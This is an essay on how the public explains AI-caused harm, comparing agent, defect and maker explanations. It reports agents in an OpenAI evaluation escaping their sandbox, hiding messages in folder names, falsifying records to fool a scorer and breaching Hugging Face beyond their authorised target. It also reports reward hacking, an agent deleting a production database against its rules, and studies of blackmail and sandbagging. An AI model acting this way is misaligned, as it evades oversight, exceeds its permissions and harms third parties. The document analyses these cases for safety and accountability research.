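# How the public explains harm caused by AI, and what that means for oversight

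## Three explanations for harm done by AI, and the terms needed to compare them

People explain harm done by an artificial intelligence (AI) system in one or more of three ways: the system pursued an aim nobody intended, a product failed, or the company that built or ran the system made bad decisions. Psychologists, legal scholars and AI safety researchers study which explanation people choose because it can affect whom they blame, who they think should pay and how they react to news that an AI system has escaped its developer's control. A break-in at a technology company in July 2026 is an unusually well-documented case.

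### The breach of July 2026

Hugging Face runs an online library where developers share AI models and datasets. On July 16, 2026, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an intruder had entered part of its internal systems and that AI agents had run the attack from start to finish. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as running commands on a computer, with little or no human direction. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents they were. Five days later, OpenAI (2026), the company behind ChatGPT, confirmed that the agents were its own.

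OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could attack software. It used a test called ExploitGym, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a program and bring back a hidden string of characters as proof. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI had loosened the safeguards that make them refuse such work. It ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct access to the internet. Investigators from METR, an independent evaluator, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them, which the company had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

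OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 26, 2026) gives the fullest chronology. The agents reached the open internet on July 8, ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers on July 11 and widened their access the next day. From July 13 to 19 they moved through OpenAI's own research network and gained administrator access to a cluster of machines. An OpenAI security alert flagged the activity on July 19, and staff connected it to Hugging Face on July 20.

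The known damage was modest. Hugging Face established from a log of more than 17,000 events that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and it found no sign of tampering with its public models. The event matters because, according to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, it was the first publicly disclosed and verified case in which AI models broke into an uninvolved third party's systems on their own from start to finish.

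### One event, three explanations

Under the agent explanation, the agents had an aim, a passing score on their test, and broke in to achieve it, which OpenAI did not want. Under the defect explanation, the software behaved in a way its builders had not designed and the sandbox around it leaked. This is a failure like that of a car with bad brakes, and it doesn't require the software to have had an aim. Under the maker explanation, people at OpenAI decided to run powerful attack tools with weakened safeguards and too little supervision.

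Each explanation had defenders within weeks. Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* that anyone who plays the event down as something other than a misaligned AI going rogue is missing the point. The computer scientist Cal Newport rejected the idea of a rogue agent in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* He attributed the breach to the well-known unpredictability of language models and to OpenAI's "sloppiness", which combines the defect and maker explanations. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Scientific American, in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, that the test seemed neither well sandboxed nor well monitored.

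These writers disagree more about emphasis than about facts, and the three explanations can all be true. OpenAI gave all three in one document, describing behaviour that departed from the goals of the assigned tasks, previously unknown flaws in the sandbox, and its own failure to extend its usual safeguards to internal tests or to act on early warning signs. A reader who accepts all three must still decide which to act on first.

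The maker explanation often has to cover several parties. A developer builds a model, a deployer offers it to others as a service, and a user gives it instructions. The July 2026 case is simpler than most because OpenAI built the models, ran them and set their tasks. When a hospital buys a diagnostic tool from one firm and the tool runs on another firm's model, more parties could have made the bad decision.

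### Cause, intent, blame and liability

Arguments about AI harm often confuse four things that people distinguish in everyday life: causing harm, intending it, being to blame for it, and being legally required to pay for it. Suppose a dog gets through a garden gate and bites a postman. The dog caused the injury, and may have intended to bite, in whatever sense a dog intends anything. The neighbours will probably blame the owner, and they will blame him more if he left the gate open than if a stranger did. In many jurisdictions the owner must pay the postman's medical bills even if he had latched the gate carefully.

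Liability is the legal duty to pay for a harm or otherwise answer for it, and only a legal person, such as a human being or a company, can be liable. Blame is a moral judgment, so people can also blame an AI system, even though no court could order it to pay. People also seem to treat blame and liability differently when machines do harm. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites an earlier experiment in which respondents held both developers and users responsible for such harm but expected developers to pay more.

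### Crediting a machine with goals

Intent is the hardest of the four to apply to a machine, partly because people often talk as if a thing has aims without believing that it has a mind. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett's classic account of this habit, distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. In the first, the physical stance, one reasons from the thing's material make-up and the laws of nature, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In the second, the design stance, one assumes that the thing will work as its designer intended. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The assumption holds only while the clock works. If the clock were pumped full of liquid helium, in Dennett's example, one could predict its behavior only from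 the physical stance.

The intentional stance has more steps. A person first decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, then works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and what it ought to want. The person then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those goals. People who play chess against a computer do this constantly. They expect the program not to take the knight because it "knows" that it would later lose a rook.

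The strategy doesn't require the thing to have a mind. Dennett applied it to thermostats, and he recalled an electrician who explained that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into a worse one. Theriault and Young (2014) note that people speak of a car with "a mind of its own" while understanding that real mental states may need a brain. Dennett made the same point about computers in a passage quoted in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), where he said that some of them are intentional systems whether or not any computer can be conscious. He went further in *True Believers*, arguing that anything this strategy predicts reliably and in detail is a believer in the fullest sense. By his own account that thesis had persuaded few people, and one can use the strategy without accepting it.

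A person who says that OpenAI's agents "wanted the answers" may mean only that assuming this fits what the agents did, or may mean much more. Researchers who study folk models of AI, the everyday theories that people without special training use to explain what these systems do, need more than the sentence itself to find out which. Some scholars object to such wording even when it is meant loosely. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, argue that anthropomorphic language, which gives a machine human capacities, risks masking how fundamentally these systems differ from human thought.

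In Dennett's terms, people who give the agent explanation take the intentional stance toward the machine. Those who give the defect explanation keep to the design stance and treat the gap between design and performance as the fault. Those who give the maker explanation take the intentional stance toward a company's staff and managers, a use of the stance that few would dispute.

### From harm to blame

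An influential account of how people reach a judgment of blame is the Path Model, which Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, set out for cases where one human being judges another. They first separate blame from its neighbours. Anger can fall on the weather. A judgment of wrongness falls on an act ("stealing is wrong") and needs no further defence. Blame falls on a person or group, and whoever voices it must be ready to give grounds. On their model the judgment usually forms in this order:

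1. The observer notices that an event has violated a norm.
2. The observer decides whether some agent, a person or a group, caused it. If no agent did, the observer may feel angry, sad or worried but has nobody to blame.
3. The observer judges whether the agent brought the event about intentionally. The ordinary concept of intentional action has five parts: desire, belief, intention, skill and awareness.
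4. If the act was intentional, the observer considers the agent's reasons. Self-defence can remove most of the blame, and a selfish or vengeful goal adds to it.
5. If the event was unintentional, the observer considers whether the agent should have prevented it (obligation) and could have prevented it (capacity, which covers both foreseeing the event and being physically able to stop it). Blame follows only if both answers are yes.

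People follow these steps in order by default, but they skip steps when they already have the information. For example, people who hear about a school shooting know at once that the shooter caused the harm, intended it and had no excuse. The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. Many studies, including studies of five-year-olds, show that people judge intended harm more harshly than accidental harm. Others show that people blame an agent more for harm it could have foreseen, an idea that also underlies the law of negligence. Malle and colleagues concede that there is little direct evidence on obligation, and as of 2014 only their own laboratory had tested the whole model.

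The Path Model separates the judgment of OpenAI for the breach from the judgment of its agents. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent". If he is right, the model's last step still applies, which is to judge whether OpenAI had an obligation to prevent the breach and the capacity to do so. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, addressed obligation when he told Scientific American that a company that builds such a system has to be able to contain it. Joshua Saxe, a security entrepreneur, addressed capacity when he told the magazine that OpenAI should probably have cut its test environment off from the outside world altogether, though he said he did not know the details of the set-up.

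With the agents, the difficulty comes earlier, at the second step. Malle and colleagues hold that something that causes harm is a fit target of blame only if the norm applies to it because of its role or identity, and if it can understand norms, remember them and adjust its behaviour accordingly. Infants don't meet these conditions, so people don't blame a baby for breaking a vase. Experiments can show whether people think an AI system meets them.

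Standards of evidence for blaming AI may be loose. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later paper on the same model, argues that communities demand evidence from people who blame others, but demand less when the target has low status or belongs to an out-group, or when the exchange takes place online. An AI system cannot suffer socially from an unfair accusation, and much of the argument about AI takes place online. However, the paper is about blaming humans, so applying its argument to AI is a guess.

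### How much mind people see in a machine

Whether people see something as an appropriate target of blame depends heavily on mind perception, which is how much of a mind, and what kind, they think it has. For *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) collected 2,399 completed online surveys in which people compared 13 characters two at a time, including a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. Each survey covered one mental capacity, such as feeling pain, or one personal judgment, such as which character the respondent liked more.

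The ratings of 18 capacities reduced to two dimensions. The first, experience, covers capacities such as hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, and accounted for 88% of the variation. The second, agency, covers capacities such as self-control, memory, planning and thought, and accounted for only 8%. Yet when the researchers asked which of two characters would deserve more punishment for causing a person's death, the answers correlated strongly with agency (0.82) and only weakly with experience (0.22). Reluctance to harm a character showed the opposite pattern, correlating strongly with experience and weakly with agency. If the result carries over to today's AI, people could think that a system deserves punishment without thinking that it can feel anything. But those correlations are based on only 13 characters, one of them a machine, and on volunteers who answered before today's chatbots existed.

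Later work complicates this account but does not overturn it. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) notes that studies have found one, two or three dimensions, that people see less mind in AI systems than in living things, and that how much they see depends on the system's role and setting. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) cites survey research that places AI systems in a fairly narrow band on a scale from rocks to human beings, with significant variation within the band.

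### Misalignment and scheming

AI researchers have their own terms for what the agent explanation describes. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals, or uses means to a goal, that its developers and users did not want. Apollo Research defines misalignment more strictly, comparing the system's goals with those of its designer and not with those of a user who only asks for a summary of a text. A misaligned system is scheming when it also hides what it is doing from the people who oversee it.

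The breach fits the first term better than the second. OpenAI wanted its agents to pass the test, but not by attacking another company. Hobbhahn accepted the word "rogue" in this sense, for behaviour that had veered far from what OpenAI intended, and not for a model with malicious goals of its own. Many agents looked for ways to conceal their actions by falsifying the records. But *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the three outside investigators, reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and mainly targeted the automated scorer.

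### Where the explanations part

All three explanations can hold for one event, so much of the dispute is about what people believe and what follows from those beliefs. The facts of the breach don't show which explanation most people favour, or whether they would favour another if the headlines had been different. OpenAI headed its announcement "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation", and Fatimah (2026) reported it under the title *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*.

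Critics of the agent explanation worry that people who blame a machine will blame the company less. The Path Model gives no reason why they must. In the model, an observer who sees that a party contributed even modestly to the harm goes on to judge that party's conduct, and judging one party harshly does not logically require judging another mildly. People may not reason this way in practice.

The explanations also have different practical consequences. A court will examine the product if it sees a product failure, but will examine what the company knew and did if it sees careless conduct. A customer who blames a fault may come back after the repair, while one who thinks the system was pursuing an aim has reason to doubt that a patch will work. Responses perhaps differ most over misalignment. Newport told readers outside the security business that they had little to worry about personally.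 OpenAI called the matter a "warning shot" for the world, although it had more reason than anyone to play it down.

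## The case for treating the AI as an agent with aims

People who give the agent explanation defend it mainly as a way to predict what a system will do. They argue that if a system finds its own route to a goal and works around obstacles, we can predict its next move better from its goal than from its code.

The days before the breach show why it can help to treat an AI as an agent with aims. In late June 2026, OpenAI's agents took control of Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages, and used it to leave each other messages. According to OpenAI's technical report, engineers took the compromised copy offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the vulnerable routes and let the tests resume on July 7. Someone who checked only the repaired code could have missed that many agents still faced tasks they could not solve honestly and could still reach Artifactory.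 By July 8 the agents had found another unknown flaw in it and were writing their messages in the names of folders. Someone who considered what the agents were trying to do could have predicted that they would look for another way, although this prediction is easier to make in hindsight.

People who hold this view object to the word "glitch" because it suggests that fixing one piece of software ends the problem. OpenAI found similar behaviour in training tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a way into where the original was stored and copied the answer. Another had to give a social media post a particular timestamp. The site offered no way to set one, but the agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights and used them. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that the model earns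 its reward in a way the task's designers did not intend. Each success made similar behaviour more likely, and the rate of such probing rose during one of the training runs behind the main model in the breach.

### What the agents seemed to be after

Early accounts gave the agents a simple motive. On July 21, OpenAI described its models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and said the models had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's database. A day later, *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) described a plot to steal the answers. Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, wrote in Fortune that the models had concluded that stealing was the best way to get a high score.

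METR's investigation in August pointed to a stranger motive. Many of the agents had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, because the weakness they were supposed to exploit could not be exploited. Within hours of setting up their message board, agents had worked out how the test generated its secret strings, so they could produce the right answer to any task. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their work records and fail any agent that had found the string by the wrong route, so hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer or tamper with it. They hoped that records of other test runs, stored at Hugging Face, would show them how the scorer worked.

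METR had an AI model sort the written reasoning of 100 of the roughly 700 agents in the attack by motive. All 100 had joined during the busiest hour, and the model could assign several motives to each. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 in helping other agents. When it had to pick one main motive, it picked the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not have time to check this sorting carefully, and it thinks the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent could want old records for what they revealed about scoring. OpenAI's technical report from the same month, however, says that the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online.

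The difference matters in practice because protecting the answers better might have stopped agents that didn't have them, but would have done little about agents that already had them and were worried about the scorer.

The agents were worried about a scorer that did not exist. As METR understands it, OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had obtained its string, so the agents could have earned full marks by handing it in. This is probably the best evidence in the case for the agent explanation. The test environment alone does not easily explain why the agents spent days working to deceive an absent scorer. Their work makes sense if they wanted a passing score and the published paper on the test had given them a false belief about what stood in the way. Someone using Dennett's intentional stance could have predicted this work by asking what an agent would believe after reading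 that paper.

The aim of passing does not explain everything the agents did, though. Some risked or gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that could help only the others. One of them, pressed by another agent to keep its promise, wrote that its "gut says don't throw away" its remaining computing budget, then reasoned that the sacrifice was rational. An observer who assumed that each agent cared only about its own score would have failed to predict this. OpenAI suspects that the habit of cooperating carried over from training in which agents worked together through an official tool.

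### How a claim about motive can be wrong

METR inferred the agents' motives from their written reasoning, their messages to each other and their actions, and any of these can mislead.

A model's reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text it produces as it works towards an answer or an action. Researchers disagree about how closely this text matches the process that produces the behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers slipped models a hint about the right answer. The models often switched to the hinted answer, but acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in only 20–30% of cases. The reasoning in the July breach may be more trustworthy. METR found that the agents worked hard to falsify the records of their commands but seemed uninterested in falsifying their reasoning, where they discussed cheating openly.

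Messages are less reliable as evidence of motive because agents wrote many of them to get other agents to do something. For example, one agent was trying to recruit another when it said that the other agent's sacrifice would "save hundreds". Actions are harder to fake but often fit several motives. An agent might download a private dataset to look for answers or to study the scorer. The record of actions was also imperfect, because about 7% of the transcripts contained faked command results, although all the fakes METR noticed were small, obvious tests.

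METR had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so it relied on a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read them. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that Sol had lied. METR also could not test whether fresh copies of the main model would leave Hugging Face alone if told that no scorer would read their records, because OpenAI had cut off access to that model.

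### Blackmail, chimpanzees and invented scenarios

Before July 2026 the agent explanation rested largely on experiments. The best known is *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It was the source of widely reported stories about AI systems that blackmail people. The experimenters asked a model to play an AI assistant pursuing an objective for a fictional company. The company's emails, also invented, revealed that an employee who might block the objective was having an affair, and the model used the secret to blackmail the employee. *Agentic Misalignment* described models as "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions in pursuit of their goals".

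Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, think this study and others like it repeat the mistakes of several researchers in the 1960s and 1970s who believed they had taught apes to use language. A chimpanzee named Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, counted the signs, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. In one 16-sign "sentence", Nim did little more than ask repeatedly for an orange.

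The paper finds the same reliance on anecdote in research on scheming. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker online and pretended to be blind to get the worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher suggested the hiring site and did the browsing for the model.

The next complaint is weak controls. In a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models complied. That may show only that models follow instructions. Summerfield and colleagues also suspect that sinister cover stories account for much of the apparent threat. A model told both to finish a task at all costs and to shut itself down may waver between the two. A model told to recommend one dessert but given information that another is better might waver too, but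 nobody would cite that as a danger to humanity.

Summerfield and colleagues make a similar point about the blackmail study. The researchers who ran it acknowledged in their supplementary material that the scenario closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The result therefore shows that a model can produce blackmail, but is little evidence of how often one would do so in ordinary use. Summerfield and colleagues also object to saying that a model "pretends" or "understands" when it can play any number of characters, much as an actor can improvise a convincing gangster without revealing anything about his own desires. They don't claim that scheming is impossible, and they say they want better methods because they take the risk seriously.

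### What the 2026 incidents add

The July breach answers several of these objections. Nobody had scripted it as a story about a rogue AI. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, observe that people had sometimes dismissed earlier cases of cheating as contrived, but that OpenAI can hardly have expected its agents to escape. Peter Wallich, a former official at the AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that until recently people had often dismissed misalignment as science fiction.

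METR counted 533 agents that were already active on the message board when the attack began, and more than 90% of them joined in. This broke their instructions, which were to use one specified weakness and nothing else. One agent wrote that "the user only authorizes target server", and METR found no agent that concluded hacking Hugging Face was part of the task.

OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%, yet those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the board. Agents with solvable tasks serve as a rough comparison group. If the behaviour had been a malfunction unrelated to the goal, it would presumably have turned up about as often among them.

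Other objections still apply. The tasks were impossible to complete honestly, and very large computing budgets gave some agents days to look for another way. OpenAI had accidentally recreated much of what critics disliked in the blackmail scenario. After the breach, OpenAI also tested how readily a model would break into infrastructure when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT, and found that the tendency could fall more than a hundredfold. This suggests that the aim depended heavily on the setting, which supports the comparison with an actor. Defenders of the agent explanation can reply that a real company created this setting in the course of its normal work, and that the agents broke into real servers.

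Arnold and Llerena mention a more modest reading, in which the systems simply used every available means of solving the task. That is a reason to be careful with the word "deception", but under this reading the systems would still have had a goal and chosen how to pursue it, which is most of what the agent explanation requires.

Anthropic's incidents are weaker evidence. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on July 30 that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. According to TechSpot, the company had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the three incidents across six of them. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reported that a wider search had found a fourth, from January 2026. In the first three, the prompts said that Claude was in a simulation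 with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. A model that attacks a real company while believing it is in a simulation may be pursuing the aim its testers gave it.

A case at the AI Security Institute is harder to explain this way. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the testers had deliberately let it access. Anthropic did not settle on a single explanation for its own three incidents. TechSpot quotes the company as blaming a "failure of operational security" and conceding that its models are not "perfectly aligned".

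### Aims without consciousness or guilt

The agent explanation does not require the agents to be conscious, just as a chess program does not have to be conscious for its opponent to predict its moves. A person can accept this explanation and still think that the agents felt nothing and deserve no punishment.

To be guilty, the agents would also have to be fit targets of blame, which Malle and colleagues say requires the ability to understand norms and act on them. The evidence that the agents had this ability is mixed. METR found one agent that refused to join the attack on the grounds that it was malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner and ask for access because it considered this social engineering, or manipulating people. An agent with the same name had found the exposed credentials that gave the others their first way into Hugging Face. Such objections rarely changed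 what the agents did, and METR found only a few cases where an agent considered alerting a human, none of which led to an alert.

The agent explanation doesn't excuse the company either, although some critics say that talk of "rogue" AI does. Toner describes the models as attackers that set out to steal, but in the same article she also faults the industry and its regulators. She writes that AI developers had long expected an incident like this and still do not know how to prevent one. On the Path Model, that foresight makes the company more blameworthy. Toner compares AI companies to laboratories that handle deadly pathogens, and wants outside oversight of what they do with their most advanced systems before release.

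## The case for treating the AI as a defective product

People who explain AI harm as a defect start from the fact that engineers built the system, and that whatever it produces has a cause somewhere in its training, its instructions or the systems connected to it. When a car's brakes fail, investigators look for a worn part or a design error rather than a motive. Supporters of this view want AI failures handled the same way. They can accept that treating a model as having goals makes it easier to predict, and still deny that this helps anyone find what broke or how to repair it.

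Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) calls AI systems "engineered products embedded in organizational decision chains" and applies this view to purchasing contracts. A buyer cannot test a promise that a system can "see an apple", but can later show that the system fell short if the contract states the image conditions, the performance threshold and the tolerance for error.

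### The argument against human-like description

Much of this case is about the words used to describe AI. Bender and Inie trace it to the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 that programmers who named a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" were assuming what they needed to prove. He advised them to call the loop "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood anything.

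In February 2026 Nanna Inie, Peter Zukerman and Emily Bender extended the complaint to scientific papers, news articles and company blogs in "De-anthropomorphizing 'AI'". Their taxonomy, as summarised by Glessmer (2026) in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on "De-anthropomorphizing 'AI'"*, has eight categories. They include obvious cases, such as verbs of thinking and feeling, and ones that are easy to miss, such as "skills", which presuppose a mind that acquired them, and job titles like "tutor". Inie et al. warn that this language leads people to trust a system with tasks nobody designed it for, and to assume that a system that writes well also gives sound health advice. The language also makes it harder to assign blame for bad advice, and the harm may fall more heavily on some groups than on others.

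The paper's remedy is to rewrite the sentence so that people are the ones acting. "ChatGPT assisted students" becomes "the students used ChatGPT". But the rewrites do not always mention people. For example, "the model consumes data" becomes "data is used in setting model weights".

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) review the worry about responsibility in more detail in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. If a self-driving car crashes and people discuss the car's poor judgment, they may overlook its developers and operators. In the extreme case, a company could escape blame by pointing to its AI "agent". The sources they cite for this are mostly philosophical arguments, though experimenters have begun to test whether describing AI this way changes whom readers blame.

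Downes (2026) doubts that anyone is fooled. He points out that people talk this way about pets, appliances and the weather, and may simply be using familiar, easy vocabulary. Someone who complains that her printer hates her still calls the manufacturer. One answer is that the habit is automatic and unconscious even among technical experts, as Ibrahim and Cheng (2026) describe it in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*. Another is that AI vocabulary is more ambiguous than talk about printers. Travis LaCroix, Fintan Mallory and Sasha Luccioni, in an abstract quoted in Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026), argue that words like "agent" and "hallucination" are used with both a narrow technical meaning and a broad human one at the same time. A company could advertise with the broad meaning and fall back on the narrow one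 when challenged.

Freire and colleagues are less strict than Inie, Zukerman and Bender. They accept mental terms as shorthand if the writer makes the scope clear. They also propose the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues specified goals with some autonomy while people set its objectives and limits. Someone who holds the defect view could use this term to say that OpenAI's agents pursued a passing score, without crediting them with human-like intentions, but they would be conceding much of the agent explanation.

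### Safety outside the model

In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument about where to look for the fault. Their example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email itself may be ordinary, because the malicious part is the page or file behind it, which the model that wrote the email has no access to. A developer could therefore stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. They conclude that the main defences have to be outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of blocked websites.

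Narayanan and Kapoor were writing mainly about people who misuse AI, and they say the argument applies "less strongly" to accidents and reward hacking. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that choosing between them takes careful judgment. The disagreement is fairly small, since Narayanan and Kapoor also say that aligning models is worth doing. When people blame harm on a defective AI product, the product that failed may include much more than the model.

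### A deleted database and three kinds of defect

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings. On April 24, 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the software kept for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Within nine seconds, that single command erased the live customer database and the backups Railway kept on the same volume. The next morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who came to collect cars.

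Crane asked the agent why it had done this. It replied with what he called a confession, listing the safety rules it had broken and admitting that it had guessed instead of checking. On the defect view, this text is just another output, generated because someone asked for an explanation, and is weak evidence of what went wrong. The token's permissions are better evidence because anyone can inspect them. Crane seems to have partly agreed. He put the confession in his headline, but TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* noted that he gave more weight to the surrounding systems than to the model.

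Product liability law commonly distinguishes three kinds of defect, each of which points to a different mistake. Courts and legislatures are still working out how far the law covers software.

A product has a manufacturing defect when one unit differs from its design, like a bottle that leaves the factory cracked. The deletion doesn't fit this definition well, because every copy of a model contains the same learned numbers and PocketOS had not received a faulty one. The developer also built the model so that its response to the same request may vary, which makes a bad run a matter of design rather than a faulty unit.

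A design defect affects every unit, because the maker built the product as planned and the plan itself carried a foreseeable danger that a reasonable alternative would have reduced. This fits Railway well. Its interface for programs let one command destroy a volume without confirmation, and a token that Crane had created to manage web addresses could delete live data. Railway already had a safer alternative. Abdelwahab wrote on the company's blog that when a person deletes a project through the dashboard, Railway asks for confirmation and waits 48 hours before erasing anything. A similar argument applies to Cursor, which advertised "Destructive Guardrails", yet Crane says the agent broke a written rule against destructive commands. He argues that a database needs more protection than a paragraph of text the model is supposed to follow.

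A design defect in Claude itself is much harder to show, because a critic would have to say what Anthropic should have built instead. Nobody can point to the faulty number among the billions in a model, as an engineer could with a missing confirmation step. A retrained model might avoid this deletion but make some other mistake.

The third kind is a failure to warn, where the maker left out information that would have let users avoid a danger. Crane says Railway never told him how much the token could do, and that he would not have stored it had he known. Railway did state in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups, though he thinks that warning was buried. A useful warning about the model would be hard to write. "This agent may do something destructive" is true, but a customer who read it still wouldn't know which action to guard against.

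This is one party's account, written within about two days of the deletion by a man who had already contacted lawyers. PocketOS had also left a powerful token in a file where an agent could find it, and its latest recoverable backup was three months old. Even so, it is clear enough that the idea of a defect applies well to the ordinary software around the model but poorly to the model itself.

### Products without a full specification

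A defect is a departure from what a product should do. An engineer can check a brake against its design drawing, but a learned system has no equivalent. Its developers choose the data, a way of scoring behaviour and perhaps some written principles, and training then produces whatever behaviour scores well. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) describes a simulated robot that people trained by rating its attempts to grasp an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. It had learned what its raters rewarded, so it is unclear whether the robot or the rating was defective. Philip Torr, an engineering professor at Oxford, made a similar point about the July 2026 breach, telling Scientific American that it showed "the problem of misspecified goals".

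Defenders of the defect view can reply that no product has a complete specification. A court does not need a document saying that a kettle must not catch fire. People judge a product by what they can reasonably expect of it, and nobody expects a coding agent to wipe a live database unasked. A commenter on *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* similarly argues that a metal rod in a car is just as safe whether or not a safety standard for it exists, though the commenter thinks it would be foolish to use one without a standard.

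This is a good reply once the harm has happened, because ordinary expectations are enough to recognise a disaster. It helps less before release, when engineers have to decide what to test, because those expectations don't supply a list of disasters to check for. A kettle has a few uses and a few ways to fail, while an agent accepts almost any request and may have access to almost any system.

### Faults that find another way

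OpenAI's agents found a second flaw in Artifactory about a day after the company had repaired the first and restarted the tests. This is the hardest fact to explain as a product defect, because a worn brake does not look for another way to fail after a mechanic replaces it.

Korzekwa had argued three years earlier that ordinary product safety rules would not work for advanced AI. Regulators normally inspect a finished product and then decide whether to allow its release. This approach fails if a system behaves differently under inspection, or if it can do serious damage while its developer is still testing it. The breach supports the second concern, since OpenAI says an internal-only research model was primarily responsible. Product law also mostly covers things a company has sold or distributed, and nobody, including Hugging Face, had bought that model. Korzekwa still thought such rules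 could be part of a wider system.

Those who hold the defect view can reasonably answer that engineers already deal with hazards that get round barriers. Water leaks through the next crack in a dam and bacteria evolve resistance to drugs, though neither has a plan. The Centre for Future Generations' *We have no Science of safe AI* describes an expert consensus report that takes this approach, listing loss of control among "malfunctions" alongside products used in the wrong environment. The usual remedy is to install several independent barriers and keep monitoring. Ramesh (2026), in *When the sandbox won't hold*, reports that Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, recommended something similar after the breach. He faulted OpenAI for relying on an assessment made at the start of the test, when each new capability an agent acquires should prompt another one. A 48-hour delay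 on deletions can serve as one of these barriers, because it protects the data whatever route an agent takes to the delete command.

The answer is weaker where engineers have to guess the route a hazard will take. Unlike water behind a dam, some hazards can read a paper about their containment or falsify the inspection records. The relevant discipline for these is computer security, whose practitioners routinely ask what an intruder wants and will try next. Anyone who uses their methods also adopts the intentional stance. Even Alabi, in Ramesh's account, criticized OpenAI for poorly assessing the model's "intent".

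### When "glitch" becomes an excuse

Critics of human-like language say that it lets companies avoid blame for what their machines do. Describing harm as a malfunction can do the same, because a word like "glitch" makes the harm sound like bad luck. Crane reports that Railway's chief executive responded to the deletion by writing that it "1000% shouldn't be possible". That reply is an admission of failure, but it leaves out the decisions behind the failure. According to Crane, customers had asked for tokens with limited permissions for years, and Railway had not provided them.

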